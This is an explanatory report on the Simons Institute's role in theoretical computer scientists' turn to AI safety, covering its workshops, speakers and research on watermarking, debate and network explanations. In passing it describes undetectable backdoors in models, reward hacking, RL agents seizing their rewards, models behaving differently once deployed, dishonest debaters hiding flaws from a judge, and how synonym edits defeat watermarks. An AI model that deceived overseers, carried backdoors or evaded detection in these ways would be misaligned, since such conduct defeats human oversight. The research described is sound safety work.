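# The Simons Institute's influence on theoretical computer scientists' move into AI safety

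## The Simons Institute and its turn to language models

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing hosts research in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computation can and cannot do. It is part of the University of California, Berkeley, and runs programs in which visiting researchers spend a summer, a semester or a year on one subject, and most programs include workshops of about a week. The institute held a workshop on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in August 2023 and a special year on them in 2024–25. Alignment and safety came up at both. Several well-known theorists (researchers who trained in theoretical computer science or made their names in it) have taken up AI safety in the same years. Despite the overlap in dates, it is hard to tell how much the institute influenced them.

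### What theorists study, and why it might matter for safety

Theorists prove theorems about problems and the resources needed to solve them. Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory any method must use to solve them, and the study of algorithms looks for methods that use less. Cryptography uses hard problems to build codes that would take an eavesdropper impractically long to break. In all of these areas, a method is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

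Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, chiefly its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. "Safety" is a looser term, and *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports that participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop organized by Rajeev Alur could offer no single concise definition. Their suggestions ranged from a drone not hitting the ceiling to avoiding catastrophic failure. An event with "safe" or "trustworthy" in its title may therefore have little to do with alignment.

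In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to a workshop of the UK's AI safety institute, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discusses where he thinks theorems have helped with AI safety or plausibly could. His examples roughly concern what one can verify, hide or learn.

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited power. The verifier chooses its questions at random, so a prover defending a false answer can't foresee them and will almost certainly contradict itself. Around 1990, theorists proved that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, including problems the verifier almost certainly could not solve alone. This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. People supervising an AI more capable than themselves are in something like the verifier's position,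 and Aaronson recalls that the OpenAI team that recruited him in 2022 was most interested in this connection. But he notes that the theorem applies to mathematical statements, and nobody knows how to express "this AI will be nice" as one. He suspects that this is most of the problem.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued in a 2022 paper that, for certain classes of model, someone could plant a backdoor, a secret input that triggers different behavior, and that no efficient test would find it. Aaronson thinks the paper has technical issues that need further work. But the general point matters for interpretability, because having all of a model's weights may not be enough to learn what the model will do. Even deciding whether any input makes a given network output 1 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has an efficient method.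 These are worst-case results, though, and the networks that ordinary training produces may be much easier to interpret. Developers can also use the same cryptographic tools to watermark AI-generated text with a statistical signal that someone with the key can identify later.

In the 1980s, learning theorists worked out how many examples a learner needs before success on those examples carries over to new ones. In the simplest case, the learner considers N candidate rules and picks one that fits every example it has seen. If it has seen at least (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the old. Alignment researchers worry about what happens when they don't, and a model behaves well in testing but differently once people rely on it. There are few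 theorems about this situation, and Aaronson argues that from a certain perspective the whole alignment problem is of this type.

None of this amounts to a track record. Aaronson describes progress in alignment so far as "almost entirely empirical", and says that after a few years he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do. He persists because he fears that methods that merely happen to work will fail against a much more capable system. Organizers of a June 2026 workshop at STOC, one of the main theory conferences, were more confident. *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* points to practical tools from cryptography, learning theory and the mathematics of voting, while acknowledging that generative AI developed largely without theorists.

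### The institute and its directors

The institute dates from July 1, 2012, and began with $60 million from the Simons Foundation, according to the foundation's *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute* (2017). The award was for ten years, according to SIAM News' *Berkeley Tops Competition for Simons Institute in Theoretical CS* (2012). The founding director, Berkeley theorist and Turing Award winner Richard Karp, wanted theorists to look beyond their own field from the start. Yang (2012), in *$60 million Simons Foundation grant to launch theory of computing institute*, reported his hope that a "computational lens" would help with disease, climate models and internet commerce.

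Berkeley News' *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute* reports that more than a thousand visiting scientists came in the institute's first five years, for programs on subjects as far from core theory as genomics and evolutionary biology. Since the institute had already given a semester to evolutionary biology, it did not need any special concern about AI risk to give a year to language models.

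Goldwasser succeeded Karp as director on January 1, 2018, and led the institute when it took up language models. She is a cryptographer who co-invented interactive proofs and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

It is unclear who directs the institute now, and no announcement of a successor has turned up. In October 2024, Berkeley was advertising for a new director, with a deadline of November 11 and an initial term of five years. UC Berkeley's *Director and Full Professor* (2024) lists choosing "important theoretical topics" and raising money among the duties. For the spring 2025 semester, Goldwasser's title was research director of the institute's "Resilience Research Pod". The institute's calls for applicants and proposals between October 2025 and April 2026 list its associate director, Sampath Kannan, but no director.

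### How a subject becomes a program

Much of the institute's agenda comes from outside. Theorists anywhere may propose a program, and the institute encourages them to consult its leadership first. The latest call, *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals* (Kannan, 2026), set a deadline of June 15, 2026 for programs in fall 2027 "or later". Programs therefore start at least about fourteen months after the deadline, and those in 2028 closer to two years after it. The lead time is partly practical, since a typical program brings 60 to 70 long-term visitors to Berkeley, who have to arrange leave and housing.

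Long lead times make the institute slow to respond to new developments. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The institute held a one-week workshop about nine months later, but the special year began only in September 2024, when the models that had prompted the interest were well out of date. The 2026 call adds a "short intensive program" as an option, but the wait is no shorter because the deadline and earliest start are the same as for everything else in the call.

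Because the institute relies on proposals, gaps in its calendar are also hard to interpret. If it has never run a program on alignment, perhaps nobody proposed one, or perhaps somebody did and the institute chose another subject. It does not appear to publish rejected proposals.

### Language models on the calendar, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Alignment or safety in the title? |
|---|---|---|
| August 14–18, 2023 | Workshop: Large Language Models and Transformers | No |
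| Fall 2024 | Special year, first semester | No |
| Fall 2024 | Workshop: Transformers as a Computational Model | No |
| October 2024 | Workshop: Alignment, Trust, Watermarking, and Copyright Issues in LLMs | Alignment |
| January–May 2025 | Special year, second semester, with IVADO | No |
| February 3–7, 2025 | Workshop: LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience | No |
| March 31–April 4, 2025 | Workshop: The Future of Language Models and Transformers | No |
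| April 14–18, 2025 | Workshop: Safety-Guaranteed LLMs | Safety |
| By November 2025 | Workshop: Theoretical Aspects of Trustworthy AI | "Trustworthy" only |
| April 30, 2026 | Half-day workshop on AI governance | "Oversight" only |

The 2023 workshop was a broad survey in which safety had a small place. Of its 24 full-length talks, one had "aligned" in the title, another had "interpretability", a third was about formal explanations of what neural networks do, and a fourth was about watermarks. The rest covered topics such as scaling, copyright, robots and the nature of meaning.

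The special year opened in early September 2024 with a boot camp, a series of introductory lectures. On September 5, Ganguli (2024) spoke there about perspectives from physics and neuroscience in *On large language models and transformers*. Despite its theoretical-sounding title, the workshop on transformers as a computational model included a lecture that also covered interpretability, according to the summary in Class Central's *Transformers as a Computational Model*.

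The institute ran the second semester jointly with IVADO, a Montreal consortium for AI research. The program was to bring eight to ten researchers and students from Canadian universities to Berkeley as long-term visitors, and IVADO (2024) named a scientific committee of eight, half of them theorists. Its description of the aims starts with grammar, the brain and the cost of training, and later lists the alignment of AI decisions with human values alongside reliability, security and fairness. IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers* gives alignment more emphasis, predicting that alignment, trust and security "will play a central role" at the practical level. However, neither of the first two workshops that spring was about these topics. The February workshop compared language models with human minds and brains. The next, according to IVADO's *The Future of Language Models and Transformers*,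 was to explore what might follow the current approach of training ever larger models on static data.

Safety-Guaranteed LLMs, held in April 2025, was the special year's event focused on safety. The organizers, who called its flavor "futuristic" in IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*, wanted to know how a superintelligent model could be kept safe and whether theory could help answer that in advance. They proposed to contrast a Bayesian view of safety, in which a system keeps track of its own uncertainty, with a reinforcement learning view, in which it learns by trial and reward. IVADO, the Canadian partner, paid for 32 professors and students from across Canada to attend, according to its *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025). It then announced a further semester for fall 2025, on the risks of autonomous AI agents. That semester, the closest thing to a full safety program to grow out of the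 special year, was IVADO's own rather than the Simons Institute's.

The Simons Institute's calendar then went back to core theory. In the fall of 2025 the institute was publicizing boot camps on linear algebra and on emerging computing technologies, alongside clips from the workshop on trustworthy AI (Simons Institute, 2025). One clip is about control systems whose failure could be dangerous, which is closer to what engineers mean by safety than to what alignment researchers mean. Simons and a technology-policy group at CITRIS, another University of California institute, jointly organized the April 2026 workshop, which lasted an afternoon. According to Funcheap's listing, *AI Governance Workshop*, it was meant to get research findings to legislators and to ask which kinds of regulation can keep up with the technology.

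*Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Fall 2026* (Winter, 2025) announced the semester's two programs, one on spectral theory beyond graphs and the other on pseudorandomness and high-dimensional expanders. Spectral theory studies networks and similar objects through the eigenvalues of matrices. Pseudorandomness is about making things that look random to every efficient test, and expanders are sparse but very well connected structures. *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2027* (Kannan, 2026) lists one program, on symmetry in efficient computation with local constraints. Alignment has had workshops and a share of one special year, but no semester or year-long program devoted to it has turned up among those the institute has held or announced.

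### Three levels of influence

Attendance at these events is the easiest evidence of the institute's influence to document, but also the least informative. Theorists come to Berkeley for colleagues and for other programs, and many attendees were never theorists. For instance, IVADO's travel grants for the spring workshops were for researchers already working on language models or closely related topics.

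Starting safety research is a bigger step, and it is easier to trace through papers, a new job, a grant, or students with new topics. But a theorist who started after a visit to the institute may not have done so because of the visit. From late 2022 on, theorists could hardly avoid language models wherever they worked, and AI companies were hiring.

Showing that someone started working on AI safety because of the institute requires still more evidence. The best evidence would be the person's own account, or a project whose authors met at a workshop and had done no such work before. Dates can at least rule the claim out. Aaronson spoke at the August 2023 workshop and now leads a group on theory and alignment at the University of Texas at Austin, but he had already begun his alignment work at OpenAI before ChatGPT came out.

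## Who came, and the ties to Berkeley's AI groups

Safety-Guaranteed LLMs, a five-day workshop in April 2025, is the obvious place to look for any theorists the Simons Institute drew into safety research. Theorists gave three of its 23 talks, or seven under a very broad definition of "theorist".

Umesh Vazirani, a Berkeley theorist and the institute's research director for quantum computing, organized the workshop with three machine-learning researchers: Yoshua Bengio, Siva Reddy of McGill University and Sasha Rush of Cornell. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was scientific director of IVADO, the institute's Canadian partner. He also gave the Richard M. Karp Distinguished Lecture that week. According to IVADO's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the lecture covered how current training methods could lead to misuse or to an irreversible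 loss of human control.

### Counting the speakers

The table covers every timed talk on IVADO's published agenda, including Bengio's lecture but not the panel discussion. Theorists are classified as theorists regardless of employer, and the other speakers by where they mainly worked and on what. The agenda lists only affiliations, so the information about speakers' training comes from their biographies and publications.

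| Group | Speakers | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| Theorists | Boaz Barak, Shafi Goldwasser, Georgios Piliouras | 3 |
| Machine-learning researchers at universities or AI companies | Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville, Gauthier Gidel, Roger Grosse, Zico Kolter, Nikolay Malkin, Chris Pal, Ethan Perez, Aditi Raghunathan, Siva Reddy, Dhanya Sridhar, Jacob Steinhardt | 12 |
| Staff of safety organizations | Michael Cohen, Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Hilton, Geoffrey Irving, Ryan Lowe, Daniel Murfet | 6 |
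| Other | David Dalrymple (a British government research funder), Dawn Song (computer security) | 2 |

The last three groups overlap. Steinhardt, for example, was a Berkeley professor who also ran a nonprofit AI lab. But moving him to another of these groups would not change the number of theorists.

Barak, a Harvard professor who was also at OpenAI, works on cryptography and complexity theory. Piliouras, of the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is known for algorithmic game theory, which uses computational methods to study strategic behavior. Goldwasser, the institute's former director, and Barak were both on the semester's scientific committee, according to IVADO. Piliouras was therefore the only theorist among the speakers who was not already helping to run the program. By comparison, six of the speakers had IVADO affiliations.

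Hilton is harder to classify. He runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the theory behind interpretability. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) says ARC has a reputation for being "unusually theoretical and abstract". But according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, his doctorate was in set theory, a branch of pure mathematics, and he worked at OpenAI before ARC.

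Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute, has a Stanford doctorate in computer science. LawZero's page *Geoffrey Irving* lists work on computational physics and geometry, some of it for Pixar, followed by jobs at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. This is not a theorist's career, but some of his recent work resembles complexity theory. A page of his forum posts, also titled *Geoffrey Irving*, includes one from June 2025 on the need to "relativise" in debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides. In complexity theory, a proof relativizes if it still holds when every machine involved can consult the same black box.

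Murfet, a mathematician who applies algebraic geometry to machine learning, and Cohen, who proves results about idealized agents, are further from theoretical computer science. Counting all four as theorists brings the total to seven out of 23. But all four already worked for safety organizations, so the workshop could not have drawn any of them into the field.

### The August 2023 roster

Theorists gave at least a quarter of the talks at the institute's first language-model workshop, compared with about an eighth in April 2025, even though the first workshop was not about safety. The blog Nuit Blanche (2023) reposted its program of 24 full-length talks. By the same rule, at least six were by theorists: Scott Aaronson, Sanjeev Arora, Paul Christiano, Adam Kalai, Yin Tat Lee and Gregory Valiant. Counting Ludwig Schmidt, who trained in algorithms but is better known for his work on datasets,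 would make seven.

About five of the 24 talks had some bearing on safety, judging by their titles. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind spoke on "aligned" models, Christiano on formal explanations, Aaronson on watermarks, Miles Cranmer on interpretability, and Yonatan Belinkov on localization, the search for the parts of a model responsible for a given fact or behavior. Cranmer's method, which replaces a network with a short formula, is aimed mainly at scientific discovery, however. Steinhardt's talk is hard to classify from its title, which compared language models to statisticians and to adapted organisms.

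Aaronson and Christiano, the two theorists in this group, were already working on alignment. Christiano had done his doctorate in theory at Berkeley under Vazirani and founded ARC in 2021. The other theorists spoke about what models can do and how they do it. Arora, for instance, spoke about how complex skills emerge, and Valiant about how models learn simple functions from examples in a prompt.

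Kalai is the most interesting of these for the question of influence. In 2023 he was at Microsoft and spoke about models that improve at programming puzzles by generating new ones. By December 2025 he was at OpenAI and on the program committee of the *San Diego Alignment Workshop*. This order is consistent with influence, but he also changed employers in between, and nothing in either program connects the two events.

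The theorists at the 2025 workshop had also worked on safety before. Goldwasser's paper on undetectable backdoors dates from 2022. Piliouras, Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen wrote a 2023 paper on debate, with a title close to that of Piliouras's talk. Barak co-led a session on watermarking and responsible deployment at a 2024 workshop in Barbados, where Reddy was also on the program, according to McGill NLP's *Barbados Workshop 2024*.

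At both workshops, every theorist who spoke on safety had already worked on it. This is limited evidence against the institute's influence, because organizers invite people who have something to present, and a theorist just becoming interested in alignment would more likely have been in the audience.

### Who was in the audience

The audience is much harder to reconstruct. Seats were first come, first served, with an overflow room for the livestream. People could also register to watch online, and the institute planned to post the recordings publicly about two weeks later. IVADO's page for the safety workshop lists only organizers and speakers, while its pages for the other two workshops that spring, one on the future of language models and the other IVADO's *LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience*, list invited participants.

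The speaker lists also omit most of the program's long-term visitors, who could attend any of these talks. They matter more than the people who came for a week, because they had months to start a project with someone they met. Neither list would include a theorist who came to study the mathematics of transformers and took up an alignment problem while there.

The best-documented part of the audience is the delegation of 32 professors and students that IVADO sponsored. IVADO offered travel grants of 3,000 Canadian dollars per workshop and gave priority to doctoral students, postdocs and other early-career researchers, who can change research direction easily. But applicants had to be working on language models or a related topic already, so the delegation was unlikely to include complexity theorists.

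In May 2025 IVADO published a summary of what some of the students and speakers thought of the week. Most of its six themes come from machine learning and policy, such as monitoring models after release and defending them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Another theme is formal guarantees, under which the summary credits Goldwasser and Irving, among others, with having "helped inspire participants to build new bridges between AI safety and cryptography".

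That is close to a claim of influence, but the summary names no participant who built such a bridge and no resulting project. IVADO also had a stake in the event as a co-organizer, so it probably would not have published negative impressions of the week. It did report that protesters interrupted one talk to demand a complete stop to AI development.

### Speakers from BAIR and CHAI

Theorists who visit the institute share a campus with a large group of AI researchers. Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) is the university's main AI laboratory. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an alignment research center, is part of BAIR, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023). Stuart Russell, who leads CHAI, describes its goal as "provably beneficial" AI, which seems likely to appeal to theorists, whose work is proving theorems.

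In practice, CHAI has looked for proofs mostly in fields other than theoretical computer science. In October 2022 it held a workshop on provably safe AI with 51 attendees, and Russell lists formal methods, control theory, game theory and statistics among the disciplines present. Formal methods, which are used to prove that a program meets its specification, are related to theoretical computer science. Russell doesn't list complexity theory or cryptography, though his list may not be complete.

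Four of the 23 speakers in April 2025 are listed in CHAI's *Our People*: Steinhardt and Song as affiliates, Cohen as a research fellow, and Hendrycks as a former doctoral student. Hendrycks had left Berkeley to run the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Steinhardt and Song were Berkeley professors and members of BAIR.

Only Steinhardt gave a full talk at both workshops. By April 2025 he was chief executive of Transluce, a lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT* (2025). His talk, "Scalably Understanding AI With AI", matches a project described in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, in which language models look for failures in other models. His interest in alignment predates both workshops. Two years before the first, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* (2021) listed reward hacking (when a system exploits flaws in the measure it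 is trained on) and "scalable alignment" among his research directions.

Class Central's *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future* lists a 24-minute lecture Song gave at the institute's fall 2024 workshop on alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright. She returned in April 2025 to give a talk on future directions in safety research and joined Bengio, Grosse, Irving and Reddy on the panel.

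Cohen was a postdoc under Russell, and his talk was on the risk that advanced reinforcement learning agents cause human extinction. As a doctoral student at Oxford, he had studied how such agents might seize control of their own rewards, according to Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. By May 2026 he was also a scientific advisor to LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, according to his biography in *The Loss of Control of AI* (Cohen, 2026). Cohen and Bengio had worked together before they both spoke at the workshop. They wrote an article with Russell on regulating advanced AI agents, which *Science* published in 2024.

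### Shared people without a partnership

CHAI has some theorists of its own. Lijie Chen, a complexity theorist in Berkeley's theory group, is an affiliate, and Vazirani was one of his hosts when he first came to Berkeley as a fellow. Another affiliate, Nika Haghtalab, works on the theory of machine learning and on algorithmic economics. She and Russell jointly advise Mark Bedaywi, a doctoral student who started in fall 2024 and works on AI safety and the economics of computation. Joint advising is stronger evidence of contact between the two fields than a talk, because it commits both advisers for years. But CHAI doesn't say how the arrangement came about, and Haghtalab and Russell are in the same department, so they could easily have met without the institute.

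At least one person, Michael Dennis, moved from theoretical computer science to CHAI long before the institute turned to language models. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley from 2016 to 2023, working on AI and computational geometry, and then went to Google DeepMind. A Berkeley theorist who wanted to work on AI safety could therefore have gone directly to CHAI.

IVADO was the institute's formal partner for the spring 2025 semester and shared the organizing and the costs. IVADO's page for the semester lists only one other partner, a Canadian research fund. No similar agreement between the institute and either BAIR or CHAI has been found.

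Some people from the two groups have helped organize workshops at the institute on subjects other than technical alignment. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at BAIR, helped organize the February 2025 workshop on language models and the mind. In July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the institute hosted a workshop called AI and Humanity, mostly for people from law, the humanities and the social sciences. Tom Gilbert, one of its organizers, had earned his doctorate at CHAI but was at Cornell Tech by then, according to CHAI's *Simons Institute, AI and Humanity Workshop at UC Berkeley* (2022).

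Most of the remaining ties are between department colleagues. Goldwasser, Vazirani, Russell, Song and Steinhardt all hold posts in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, and would have had reasons to meet without the institute. The institute's influence, if any, should be easier to see among visitors from elsewhere, who might not otherwise have spent months near an alignment group.

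## The research presented, and whether it reaches frontier models

Watermarking is the only safety-related theory presented at the institute's events that AI companies have clearly put into frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Research on debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems, has produced a few experiments and some theorems that rely on demanding assumptions. The Alignment Research Center's work on explaining neural networks is still limited to toy problems and, like watermarking and debate, began outside the institute.

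### Watermarking

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Scott Aaronson proposed replacing this random pick with one that looks random but that someone with a secret key can recognize later.

The key goes into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. For each candidate i, the function takes the last few tokens and i, and returns a number r_i between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), as Aaronson explained on the podcast AXRP (2023). A small p_i makes the exponent large, so the software picks an unlikely token only if its r_i is very close to 1.

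To anyone without the key, the watermark doesn't change the probability p_i that the model picks token i, which Aaronson says surprised people when he explained it. The r_i can be treated as independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Let X_i = r_i^(1/p_i). X_i is below x exactly when r_i is below x^(p_i), which has probability x^(p_i), so X_i has density p_i · x^(p_i − 1). If X_i = x, the model picks token i when every other X_j is below x. The probability of this is the product of the other x^(p_j), which is x^(1 − p_i) because the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. Multiplying the density by this gives p_i · x^0 = p_i, and integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives p_i.

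The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It recomputes r for each token and adds up the scores −ln(1 − r). In ordinary text r is uniform, and each token's score averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. In watermarked text r tends to be higher. Suppose that at every step the model gives two tokens a probability of 1/2 each. The rule then picks whichever has the larger r, and the larger of two such scores averages 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Over 100 tokens, ordinary text scores about 100, give or take 10, and watermarked text about 150. Ordinary text would almost never score that high by chance, because the excess of 50 is five standard deviations. With only 25 tokens, the excess would be 2.5 standard deviations.

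In real text, though, the next token is often nearly certain. Aaronson notes that GPT gave "hill" a probability above 99% after "The ball rolls down the", and a token like that adds almost nothing to the signal. He proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows like (1/δ²) · log(1/α), where α is the acceptable chance of error and δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length of text required.

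Aaronson did this work at OpenAI. By November 2022 he was publicly describing the scheme and a working prototype, according to his *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. His talk at the institute, which he mentions in *Palate cleanser* (2023), came nine months later. But the institute did help the idea spread. Aaronson had not published a paper on the scheme, so *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) cites the recording of the talk, and Jeremy Goldwasser's *Watermarking Notes* also points readers to it.

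Aaronson's guarantee breaks down if someone sees two outputs that share a long enough run of tokens, because the same context produces the same r_i. The theorists Christ, Gunn and Zamir removed this weakness in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). Their scheme samples normally until the text contains enough randomness, then uses that text as the seed for watermarking the rest. Without the key, no efficient method can tell the watermarked model from the original, however many prompts one tries.

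Sam Gunn was at Berkeley, where the institute is based, but the paper's acknowledgments list the National Science Foundation and several companies, not the institute. A follow-up, *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), credits Google, Amazon and the foundation, and Miranda Christ did that work while a student researcher at Google. Researchers usually thank an institute that hosted them, so this is decent evidence that the work happened elsewhere, though a conversation at a workshop could still have helped.

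Google was the first to put a text watermark into a large product. Its method, SynthID-Text, draws candidate tokens from the model's own distribution and enters them in a knockout tournament, where keyed pseudorandom scores decide each match. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) compared user feedback on about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, and found no significant difference. They found their method easier to detect than Aaronson's rule, especially when the model is fairly certain of its next token. All of them worked at Google, including Jonah Brown-Cohen, who also works on debate. Aaronson calls the Google method "extremely similar" to his own.

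According to Aaronson, OpenAI held back from watermarking for years partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor that didn't watermark its text. Then the European Union's AI Act required providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain, which it planned to switch on by default for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks. Under Aaronson's rule, the same key and context always produce the same token, which makes repeated answers less varied. textGrain leaves some of the randomness in place and limits how much the watermark may use. OpenAI reported no meaningful loss on benchmarks for its frontier model Astra.

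Anthropic has announced a watermark built on Google's method, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). In *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026), the French company Mistral presented another watermark, which uses Aaronson's rule in a different mathematical form.

These watermarks are still easy to damage. OpenAI's detector, set to flag 1% of unmarked text, caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and 80% of 200-token ones, according to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In another test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%. Replacing 25% cut it to 17%, as Rijo reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes the technology as early, "with significant limitations".

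Small edits do a lot of damage to Aaronson's watermark. In the version he described in 2023, each r depends on a run of five tokens, so changing one token can spoil five scores. If someone changes a random quarter of the tokens, only about 0.75^5, or 24%, of the runs stay intact. In the example above, the excess would fall from 50 to about 12, just over one standard deviation. Translating the text into another language and back removes the signal entirely. Aaronson would like a watermark in the ideas rather than the words, but nobody has defined one well yet.

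### Debate

In debate, AI systems argue before a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI by people or systems less capable than it is. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018.

The judge acts as the weak verifier in an interactive proof. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a million-step calculation that the judge can't repeat. The debater must state the intermediate result at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. They split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check. A debater who gave a false result must have lied about some step, and a competent opponent can find that step this way.

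Early versions of debate could require an honest debater to do far more computation than anyone could manage. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras's 2023 paper on "doubly-efficient" debate presented versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially more. Their theorems cover questions that a step-by-step computation, which may consult human judgment, could in principle settle, and they assume that the honest debater can carry out that computation.

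But a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in a false claim by splitting the claim into many plausible steps. The opponent then knows that something is wrong but can't say where. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator only assigns each a probability, without having to locate the flaw. If both sides play their best strategies, the prover's claims are correct most of the time.

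This guarantee depends on several assumptions, which the UK's AI safety institute (AISI) sets out in *Computational Complexity Theory*. The answer must not depend on any single step, so the prover needs several independent pieces of evidence. The prover must also estimate probabilities accurately, and the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm.

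Independence looks hardest of these to secure in practice. An AI system could offer ten pieces of evidence that all trace back to one source, and human judges share biases, so adding more judges may not help. The theorems guarantee nothing for questions without a perfect answer, and AISI warns that in that case "the debate could output anything".

The best-known experiments tested simpler kinds of debate than prover-estimator debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. With debate, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, up from 60% with no help, and judge models answered 76% correctly, up from 48%. Kenton and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, found mixed results in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) when the debaters had no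 information that the judge lacked. This case is more worrying because a person supervising a much more capable system may have the same documents and still not follow the argument. Both experiments used models that are now more than two years old. No company is known to rely on debate to supervise a frontier model.

The original proposal and the 2023 theorems came well before the April 2025 workshop where Irving and Piliouras spoke. The paper on prover-estimator debate came out about two months after the workshop, probably too soon for the work to have started there.

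### Explaining a network

Researchers usually estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it on many inputs. A million trials can show that failures are rarer than roughly one in a million, but that isn't enough for a system that billions of people use every day. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold. If researchers could show from the model's internal workings that each condition has a probability below 10^−10, the combined risk would be below 10^−30, which testing could not establish. ARC currently aims to understand models from the inside at least as well as one can by sampling their outputs.

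This only works if the explanations exist. Mathematicians have an informal principle that an outrageous coincidence always has a reason, and ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture makes that precise. Christiano first stated it for random circuits, and Aaronson gives a version for neural networks. His version considers a network that reads 2n bits and outputs n numbers, where an output is bad if all n numbers are negative. In a random network, each input gives a bad output with probability about 2^−n. There are 2^(2n) inputs, so about 2^n of them should give bad outputs, and a network with none would be an extraordinary coincidence.

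Christiano conjectures that every such network has a short certificate that a fast checker would accept, and that the checker would reject every certificate for about 99% of random networks. The certificate serves as an explanation, or at least as evidence that the network's good behavior is not an accident. If the conjecture is false, some networks may behave well or badly for reasons that no short explanation captures. Even if it is true, finding the certificate could be impractically slow.

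Aaronson is skeptical, because he suspects that when a network has no bad outputs, the reason will typically be inscrutable. For random networks, the question makes sense only if the outputs for different inputs are close to independent, at least in pairs, as the calculation above requires. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, proved that this holds only if each neuron's activation function, which turns its input into its output, averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test but passes if one subtracts a suitable constant. The theorem covers networks that have random weights and are exponentially wider than they are deep, and frontier models have neither property.

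ARC was already working on formal explanations before Christiano spoke about them at the institute in August 2023, and its researchers continued the work at ARC. Cryptographers have also proved that, under standard assumptions, certain safety filters must fail, a limit much like the one on finding backdoors.

### Does theory lag behind practice?

Aaronson himself makes the most basic complaint, that progress has been almost entirely empirical. He had already made it in the abstract of a 2024 talk, *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science*.

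Others object to the assumptions. *Science of Safe AI*, which came out of a National Science Foundation workshop, criticizes many methods for making models robust because they use "narrow and artificial threat models". For example, researchers often protect image classifiers against tiny changes to pixels, when the real problem is rain or fog. The paper also says that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. Much the same objection applies to the theorems on debate and random networks. It mostly doesn't apply to watermarking, because the mathematics uses only the model's output probabilities and assumes nothing about what happens inside. One proof therefore covers every new model, but for the same reason a watermark does nothing to improve a model's goals.

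A harsher critic, siddevic (2026), recently left academia after a doctorate partly in learning theory. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, he says he became cynical about papers in which "a small group of researchers were applying the same bag of tricks" to nearly identical problems. He is criticizing learning theory and algorithmic fairness rather than alignment, but theorists who take up alignment could easily bring the habit with them.

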